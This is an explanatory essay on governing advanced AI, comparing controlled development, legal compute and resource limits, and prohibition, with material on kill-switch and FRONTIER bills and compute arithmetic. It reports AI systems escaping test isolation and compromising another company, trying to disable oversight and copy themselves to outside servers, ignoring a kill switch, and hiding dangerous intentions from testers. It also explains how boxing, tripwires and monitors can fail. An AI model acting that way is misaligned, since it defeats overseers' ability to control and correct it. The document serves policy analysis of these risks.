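# Governing advanced AI by limiting its access to resources, compared with controlled development and prohibition

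## The three options and what each one regulates

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means today's most capable general-purpose AI systems, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the stronger ones that companies are trying to build. Some researchers and officials fear that such systems could help people do great harm or could escape human control. Governments that share this fear have three broad options. Under *controlled development*, a company may build an advanced system if it tests, contains and monitors the system and can shut it down. *Resource limits* are legal rules that cap or put conditions on the computing power, network access, money or property available to an AI developer or an AI system. *Prohibition* is a legal ban on building or running a class of AI systems, whatever precautions the developer takes.

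All three options regulate AI technology itself, not only its uses. Legal scholars have mostly written about questions raised by particular applications, such as who pays when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for rules that begin earlier, during research and development, partly because AI systems pick up abilities that surprise even their developers. The options differ mainly in which stage of that process they regulate.

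### Building and running an advanced AI system

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, often billions or trillions of them, called weights or parameters. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes how *training* sets these numbers. A computer runs the model on a task, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. Because the model learns the task without anyone spelling out the steps, its developer cannot read the weights and see what the system will do.

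Training an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power (*compute*) and skilled people to combine them (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The compute comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and measure hardware speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Training takes more operations when a model has more weights, learns from more data or goes over the same data more often.

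Running the finished model to get answers or actions is called *inference*. One answer costs a tiny fraction of what training cost, but a popular model answers millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues think that most AI compute now goes to inference. They cite an older estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its own workload. The model itself is a file. Llama 2, a leading model that Meta published in 2023, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and Arbel and colleagues note that a home internet connection can download it in a little over an hour. A government can count the chips in a building, but it has no comparable way to recall a file that people have copied.

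An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering questions. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents as AI systems that actively pursue goals. A developer connects a model to software tools such as a web browser, a programming environment or a payment service. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. While a chatbot can do useful work with only a user's question, an agent often needs a live network connection, accounts on other people's websites, and some money.

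| Stage | What it takes from outside | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of linked chips, electricity, data, capital | Chipmakers, cloud companies, power companies, investors |
| Inference | Chips and electricity for as long as people use the model | Mostly the same firms |
| Action as an agent | Everything inference takes, plus network access, accounts and means of payment | Network operators, websites, banks and payment firms |

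The right-hand column matters to a legislator because a law can require each supplier, whether a person or a company, to check, refuse or report. Sastry and colleagues found in early 2024 that most AI developers rented their compute, and that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominated the rental market outside China.

### Conduct, resources or existence

Controlled development regulates the developer's conduct. Officials enforce it by checking whether the company ran the required tests, reported the results and kept the means to switch the system off. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later rescinded, was an example. According to Sastry and colleagues, it required companies to notify the government of any model they planned to train with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and to share the results of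 their safety tests. It also required reports on any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

Those figures were *compute thresholds*, amounts above which duties begin. Thresholds are a tool of controlled development, and a company could exceed these by any amount if it filed its reports. A *compute cap* is a resource limit, an amount or rate that nobody may exceed. The two are easy to confuse because legislators write both in the same units and may even choose the same number.

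A resource limit regulates the inputs to AI development, such as compute. Whether a company complies depends only on how much it uses, however careful or careless it is. This makes the rule easy to check, because an inspector can measure the amount used without judging whether a safety test was good enough. It also makes the rule crude. Aguirre, who favours caps, concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk.

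Prohibition regulates whether a system may exist, so the law has to define what it forbids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Sanders and Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, does this mostly by ability, covering systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Somebody then has to decide what a system can do, ideally before it exists. For this reason, Aguirre wants prohibitions to be defined as crisply as possible, and he would leave the grey areas to institutions that manage the systems society permits.

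Few serious proposals rely on only one of the three options. Aguirre combines compute caps with strict legal liability and a licensing system for the most capable models, and he expects the caps to amount to a ban on superintelligence in practice. A low enough cap can have the same effect as a prohibition, but the effects can differ once methods improve. If a developer finds a way to build the feared system with a hundredth of the compute, the cap no longer stops it, but the prohibition still applies, though the authorities may find a breach much harder to detect.

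### Limits on the builder and limits on the system

Limiting an AI's resources can mean limiting what a developer can use to build a system, such as chips, electricity or total operations, or limiting what a finished system can reach or own, such as websites, bank accounts, rented servers or property. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that autonomous systems could acquire money and influence. A ceiling on training compute addresses this risk only indirectly, by making such systems less likely to appear. A rule against software holding a bank account addresses it directly but doesn't limit how capable the software is.

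The limits also differ in when they apply. A limit on building an AI system applies before the system exists and has little effect once its weights are saved, while a limit on its access to resources must hold whenever the system is running.

Inference compute falls under both headings, because the developer pays for it and the running agent uses it. An agent with a working payment card could rent more of it from a cloud company, so limiting the agent's money also partly limits its compute.

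Law alone will not usually keep an AI system within such limits. The threat of fines and prison gives people and companies a reason to obey a statute, but software has no such reason to comply. Aguirre concludes that because AI systems cannot bear responsibility, the law must place it on the people and organisations behind them. A technical barrier restricts the system directly, for example through a network with no route to the internet, a spending ceiling that a bank enforces on every transaction, or, in one of Aguirre's suggestions, a chip that performs a licensed number of operations and then stops until it receives new permission.

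A company can obey the law in good faith and still lose control of its system. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). If no law requires a barrier, the company that built it can remove it when a competitor pulls ahead. So a resource limit usually needs both a law and a barrier. A limit on buying chips comes closest to an exception, because the law binds the seller and lacking the hardware is a sufficient barrier for the buyer.

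### One company under each option

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 10^27 operations on 100,000 chips, then release it as an agent that browses the web and buys things for its customers. The training run is ten times the size at which the duties in Biden's order began, and in March 2025 Aguirre believed that no existing system had used that much computation.

Under controlled development, the company could go ahead with the run regardless of its size. It would have to tell a regulator about the run, test the model in a closed environment before connecting it to the internet, monitor the agent once customers have it, and keep a way to shut it down. Bad test results might delay or stop the release.

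Under a resource limit, whether the company could go ahead would depend on the figures in the law. Aguirre's proposed cap starts at 10^27 operations for all the compute that goes into any output of a model. This run would use the whole allowance, so compliance could depend on how the regulator counts. The other kind of resource limit would restrict the agent rather than its training, perhaps to approved websites and an account that a named person controls, with a spending ceiling. The company could satisfy a pure compute cap by halving the run, without showing that its model was safe.

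Under prohibition, the size of a training run is at most a clue to whether the planned system falls within the banned class. If it does, the company may not start, even with better tests or fewer chips. If it doesn't, the ban does not apply. The ban is hard to apply when the company does not know what its model will be able to do until it has trained it.

### Earlier versions of the distinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), though he had engineers in mind rather than legislatures. He treated controlling a very capable AI as a principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts for another whose interests it may not share. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to find a house and cannot tell how many houses that person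 looked at. Bostrom divides the remedies into *motivation selection*, which tries to give the AI goals that suit its makers, and *capability control*, which tries to limit what the AI can do, whatever its goals. Capability control includes both confining the AI and restricting its resources.

Bostrom calls confinement *boxing*. Engineers can box a system physically by removing robot arms and anything else it could act with, and perhaps by surrounding it with a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Boxing can also restrict what the system communicates, in the extreme case to "yes" or "no" answers through a text terminal. Bostrom thought that physical boxes might have weak points nobody had considered, and that a clever system could persuade the people who talk to it to let it out.

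Bostrom calls restricting an AI's resources *stunting*. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained (2021)*, which sets out his scheme in a table, describes it as running the AI "on inferior hardware or using inferior data". According to Danaher, Bostrom saw a dilemma in this method, because a system stunted too much is just another piece of unintelligent software, while one stunted too little may overcome the handicap. Withholding data is no more reliable, since a system given only facts about, say, peptide chemistry might infer a good deal about the world from them. Bostrom's list of capability controls also includes incentives, which make it in the AI's interest to cooperate, and *tripwires*, which shut a project down when monitors detect an escape attempt, a sudden new ability or a suspicious change inside the system.

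Much of this has passed into policy. Boxing became the isolation that controlled development relies on, and a compute cap is close to stunting imposed by law, with the same dilemma about where to set the level. But Bostrom's engineers could stunt only their own machine. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, points out that a restrained AI risks being overtaken by an unrestrained one as soon as another developer takes less care. A commenter there, writing as a political scientist, added that rival states and competing agencies would never behave like the single careful "we" of the discussion. If they are right, a resource limit will achieve little until the law imposes it on every developer who could build the system.

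*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*, makes the legal proposal. It concerns *long-term planning agents*, systems that choose between plans by how well each is likely to serve a goal over a long period. The central case is an agent that developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Such an agent picks the actions that bring it the most reward. Because people can withhold the reward, an agent that plans far better than they do has a strong incentive to remove them from the process if it gets the chance.

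Testing does not settle whether a given agent would do so. Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained why in a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A tester who offers the agent a real opportunity to escape may lose control of it. A fake opportunity works only if the agent does not recognise it as fake, and an agent that does has every reason to behave well until its release. Cohen and his colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

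The argument is strongest for an agent that only maximises reward, and weaker for a model whose abilities come mainly from imitating human text. Cohen would exempt pure imitators of people from the ban. In the Center for AI Policy interview, he also granted that some long-term planners would be harmless or even splendid, and that the law would cover some of them because nobody yet knows how to identify them. He would relax the rules once researchers could. Some academics dismiss the whole argument as speculation, but Cohen complains that they seldom say which step they reject.

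Cohen's proposal combines prohibition with resource limits. It would ban a class of systems and enforce the ban by controlling the inputs. A regulator can count computing operations before there is an agent to examine. For other countries, Cohen suggested that the United States either restrict their access to the same resources or sign treaties with them. Choosing the limit is difficult. When asked whether the number of operations could mark the boundary, he called the measure crude. He guessed that a safe level was "10 to the 20 something" but said it might be "10 to the 30 something", so a run of 10^27 operations could fall on either side of the limit.

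## The case for continued development under controls

Nobody knows how much computing power would make an agent dangerous, so supporters of controlled development would rather judge each model once it is built than set a limit in advance.

The large AI companies and members of both parties in the US Congress favour this approach. On 23 July 2026, members of both parties introduced two bills in the House of Representatives. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would put the largest developers under continuing federal supervision. It has three sponsors from each party, led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (LegiScan, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, comes from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require companies to keep the means to shut down their systems and would let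 the government order a shutdown. Neither bill had become law by the end of November.

### Why supporters want development to continue

"AI is going to keep advancing, and it should," Rep. Moran said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In the same announcement, Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, called brakes "the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to release them sooner and to win customers who have more at stake. If he is right, controls would bring the benefits of AI sooner. But Beall gives no figures, and his prediction depends on customers being able to tell a well-controlled system from a badly controlled one.

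Supporters also argue that safety researchers need capable models to study, because a weak model cannot attempt much of what people fear. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which backs Lieu's bill, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. Researchers learned this by building and testing such models. This argument supports building some capable models for study, but it doesn't show that companies should sell them to millions of people or start on the next generation before anyone understands the current one.

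Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). On this view, a country that stops building hands the lead to one that doesn't. The argument is weaker for competition between American companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a controlled slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with him. If each company would slow down provided the others did, a law could make them do it together, but an American law could not make a developer in another country join them.

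Finally, supporters say that rules can tighten as evidence comes in. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," said Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the minimum requirements for companies' safety plans every year. They could not widen the bill's coverage, however, because it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that figure but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

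Some people who want much stricter rules support these bills as a start. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group concerned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, backs the Kill Switch Act and says more work is needed. Roman Yampolskiy, a professor at the University of Louisville, called the FRONTIER Act a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026).

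The Trump administration prefers voluntary controls. Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call that the president signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models (the most capable ones) days before Obernolte and Trahan published a first draft of their legislation in June. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

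### From the safety plan to the incident report

Under most versions of controlled development, the developer starts by writing a *safety framework*, which states which abilities the company would consider dangerous, how it will look for them and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Companies began writing these voluntarily, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315.

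The FRONTIER Act would extend the requirement nationwide. It would apply to any frontier developer that, over the previous three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The decision about internal use matters because a company may run a powerful model on its own work for months before customers see it.

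Next, the developer tests the model. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, partly through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to fall into this category. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce it. The Commission can demand documents, conduct its own examination of a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

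The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish their risk assessments by the day they release a model, but they would not need permission to release it. Senate negotiators have considered going further. According to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block a release. The company could challenge that decision in court. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

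Testing also requires a standard for deciding which models pass. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk, given the likelihood and size of each, but the bill gives no method for comparing them. A company could argue that a model likely to save thousands of lives through medical research should pass even if it has some chance of helping a terrorist kill hundreds. Officials might accept that argument, but the people exposed to the risk may not be the ones who benefit from the research.

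The rules cover isolation and monitoring in much less detail. Neither the EU Act nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to test its models on a network with no route to the internet. The EU Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. The FRONTIER Act requires the company to explain in its framework how it protects its weights from theft and responds to serious incidents, and to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Within those requirements, the company decides how tightly to confine a model during testing, which is a lot of discretion over a step that controlled development depends on heavily.

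The FRONTIER Act would then have outsiders check the company's work in two ways. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A company could pass this audit with a weak framework, as long as it followed it. For the biggest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, a federally licensed *independent verification organisation* would also judge whether the precautions were good enough, and report at least every six months. If it recommended changes, the company would have 14 days to say what it would do, and the verifier another week to say whether that was adequate.

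Fathom, which developed the idea, wants verifiers to compete. But developers choose their own verifiers, so a verifier could win business by being lenient as easily as by being skilled. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the Commerce Department revoke a verifier's licence, for instance when models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct, so verifiers' main incentive to be honest would be the risk of losing their licence.

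When something goes wrong, the developer has to report it. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The New York law will allow 72 hours, as would the FRONTIER Act. The incidents reportable under the FRONTIER Act include stolen weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If officials have the power to act, a quick report gives them a chance to do so while the incident is still going on.

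### The power to order a stop

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In the United States, by contrast, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities, according to Lieu's office.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days. During that time the company could ask the department for a hearing, but could go to court only to argue that the law was unconstitutional. After making a written finding, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it by showing that the danger persisted.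 Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. Without this rule, a company could evade an order by slightly adjusting the model's weights and renaming it.

Anthropic has circulated a bill that would require a judge's approval to block a model's release. Tom's Hardware, citing Politico, reports that the government could block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Officials could act on that risk before any harm occurred. An outside evaluator who foresaw such an event would notify the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department would then take its evidence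 to a federal judge in Washington, who would make the decision.

This arrangement makes it harder for an administration to switch off a company's product for political reasons, which is a danger when one official can act alone. But it also requires the government to prepare a case and persuade a judge while the model may already be doing harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, the order would come before judicial review.

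The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Department the only agency that could order a stop, and it would bind even the president. An order that another agency issued because of an imminent catastrophic risk would be unenforceable unless the law authorizing it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. The AI Kill Switch Act, which gives shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, contains no such reference. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that the department had no authority to issue it.

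Fathom has a different complaint about the FRONTIER Act. It wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill as introduced, the verifier can recommend a repair and the company must publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report, but the bill's strongest power is available only once a catastrophe is imminent.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act would work

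The AI Kill Switch Act has one test for the system and another for the company. Developing the system must have required more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud computing prices. The company must operate the system, offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts personal, academic and other non-commercial uses.

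The first test counts dollars, so its coverage changes with market prices. If cloud prices halved, computing power once worth $150 million would be worth $75 million, and a model built with it could drop out of coverage without becoming less capable. The revenue test could also delay coverage. If officials counted revenue separately for each model, one that went on sale in March 2027 could not qualify before January 2028, however fast it sold. Homeland Security would have to update both definitions every year and could fix these problems if it noticed them in time.

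A covered company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing answers or actions;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

This list does not include slowing the system by cutting its computing power, although Lieu's office says the bill requires companies to be able to "throttle" their systems. The bill only directs Homeland Security to consider requiring graduated responses, in which a company might reduce the system's compute, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version before shutting everything down. Officials would also have to consider whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A power company that relied on the model might cope with a slower service or an older version, but not with a sudden shutdown.

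Homeland Security could issue an order once it had determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that a *covered incident* had occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
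- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a *loss-of-control scenario*.

Only one of these requires any harm, so the government could act early. The last is so broad that an office agent that deleted a colleague's files to finish a task faster might count as pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which would clearly rule out shutting down a national service over some lost files.

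A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If it received an order, it would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

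Most violations would carry a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. At the higher maximum, a company that earned $500 million a year from its system would owe a year's revenue after 25 days. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the same fine would take less than a sixth of its revenue. The department's power to ask the Attorney General for a court order may matter more than the fine for a company that size.

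| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground for an order | A listed incident that has already occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge |
| When a court can rule | After the order | After a final order, except on constitutional claims | Before any stop |

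A company's kill switch may not work when it is needed. Tom's Hardware reports that one OpenAI agent failed to respond to a kill switch and bypassed several fail-safes before people stopped it by hand. A company's switch also does not control copies that other people run from published weights.

### Whether the bill would have covered the July breach

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, and Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind it. The bill's text makes this doubtful. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill covers systems companies offer to others. The breach began during what OpenAI called "an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would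 need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

A government lawyer could reply that the agent's actions no longer counted as red-teaming once it was inside another company's computers, because the AI Kill Switch Act defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place, among other conditions, in a controlled environment. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was still a test. Congress could settle the point by excluding only what a system does inside the test environment.

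That amendment would not deal with the unreleased model. Lieu's office names GPT-5.6 Sol as the model that escaped. A company might have duties for a model it sells but none for an internal model running beside it. To close this gap, the bill would have to cover systems that a company builds or uses internally, as the FRONTIER Act does. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the breach within 72 hours, since loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if it starts in a test. An emergency order is less certain. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to find an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might not have reached that level.

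### Promises under competition

Critics of controlled development doubt that companies will keep to their precautions when these conflict with their interests. Their best example is Anthropic, a company known for caution. Its voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to require the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

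Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It replaced its promise to pause with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. The reasoning is sensible for a single company, but it means the promise lapsed when people would most want it, with several companies racing and none clearly ahead.

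Supporters of legislation reply that if every developer has to meet the same requirements, no company falls behind its competitors by meeting them. This is a good argument for binding rules over voluntary ones, but its strength depends on what the statute requires. The FRONTIER Act requires a company to follow its own framework but lets the company change it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days of a significant change. Anthropic could have made its February revision under the bill if the new policy had met the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. A verifier might have objected, and pointing to a competitor's lead would have been a weak response. But the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause unless the department had chosen to require one.

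As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. Technology companies want a single national standard to avoid having to follow many different ones. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

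Under that version of the bill, states could not add to the federal minimum if it proved weak. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would leave more protective state laws in force. California could then keep a stricter rule while the federal government learned from experience, but companies would still have to follow more than one set of rules.

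## The case for legal limits on computing power

Supporters of limits on compute want the law to control access to chips, because a company can rewrite its safety framework when competition makes the old one inconvenient, but it cannot train a large model without enough chips. Sastry and colleagues made this case in detail in a 2024 paper. The 19 authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, compared compute with the other things a developer needs and concluded that governments would find it the easiest to control. They list possible measures ranging from reporting rules to caps, but say they disagree about which would be desirable.

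### What makes compute easy to govern

Limiting compute is worthwhile only if developers need a lot of it, and their spending suggests that they do. According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so companies made up the difference by buying more chips. Researchers have also found *scaling laws*, under which a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve as its developer adds compute, data and parameters.

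Large amounts of compute are detectable. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site like that needs permits and a large electricity connection, and satellites can photograph it. An owner might still hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Photographs also don't show what the computers are doing. To learn that, officials would need the owner to monitor customers' work and distinguish AI from other work, which raises privacy problems.

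Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Data and algorithms lose this property once somebody publishes them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed. The owner of a data centre who notices a hacker using its chips can cut off the hacker's access, but can't get back a stolen copy of a model.

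Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nobody can measure a research team's skill that way. Even citation counts, a common measure of scientists' work, vary by field and favour older researchers.

Finally, the *supply chain is concentrated*. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of advanced AI chips. Nvidia, which designs AI processors for data centres, had more than 90% of that market in early 2024. If these companies followed a rule, it would reach almost every large developer. A developer trying to avoid it could not easily find another supplier, since ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

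The argument is weaker for inference. One copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips, and people can often compress it to run on fewer, so officials could easily miss it. Sastry and colleagues therefore want governments to regulate development as well as use. They add that a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it, because a system running inside the company may have easier access to private code and even its own weights.

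### Turning operations into chips and days

Even specialists sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gives the threshold in the EU's AI Act as 10^25 operations per second, although the threshold is a total number of operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so reaching that speed would take about ten billion of them.

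Engineers can estimate the total before training starts. For a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the calculation for them includes only the parameters in use.

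The time a run takes depends on the hardware:

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of the chips' top speed that the developer achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If each chip performs 10^15 operations per second at top speed and utilisation is 40%, a run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days. A run of 10^27 would occupy 100,000 chips for about 290 days, or 300,000 chips for a little over three months.

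Developers often keep secret how much computation they use to train a model, so outsiders mostly have to estimate which models would exceed a given limit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

| Total operations | Where the number appears | Hardware and time | Models above it |
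|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 10,000 chips for 29 days | GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (largest version), Grok 4 |
| 10^26 | Biden's 2023 order, FRONTIER Act | 100,000 chips for 29 days | Grok 4 |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 100,000 chips for 290 days | None of these three |

Leading models can quickly outgrow a fixed cap. The compute used to train them grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and May 2024, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article. If developers kept up that pace after Grok 4, the largest training run passed 10^27 operations around the start of 2026, and Aguirre's cap may already forbid the newest models. But the pace may have slowed, because money and chips are limited.

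The law also has to define what counts as an operation. Newer chips do much of their arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers, which lets them perform more operations per second. *How to not build AGI*, the policy chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, equates 1,000 Nvidia H100s with about 100 of the company's newer B200s. Biden's order counted both integer and floating-point operations. A statute that counted only high-precision operations would leave out much of the computation.

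### Reporting, registration and customer checks

The mildest rules only require information. Under Aguirre's proposal, a company would report the compute used to train and operate any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second. Companies would start with good-faith estimates every three months and later have to supply cryptographic proof. The per-second threshold corresponds to about 1,000 H100s running a model, so the rule would also cover a company that served a popular model without having trained a large one.

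Registration moves the duty from the developer to the owner of the hardware. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) would have required owners of large enough data centres to report their names and the centres' locations to a new office in the Commerce Department. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill in the Senate with a bipartisan group of four colleagues in December 2024. It lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later, but it remains a useful model because it combined several of these instruments.

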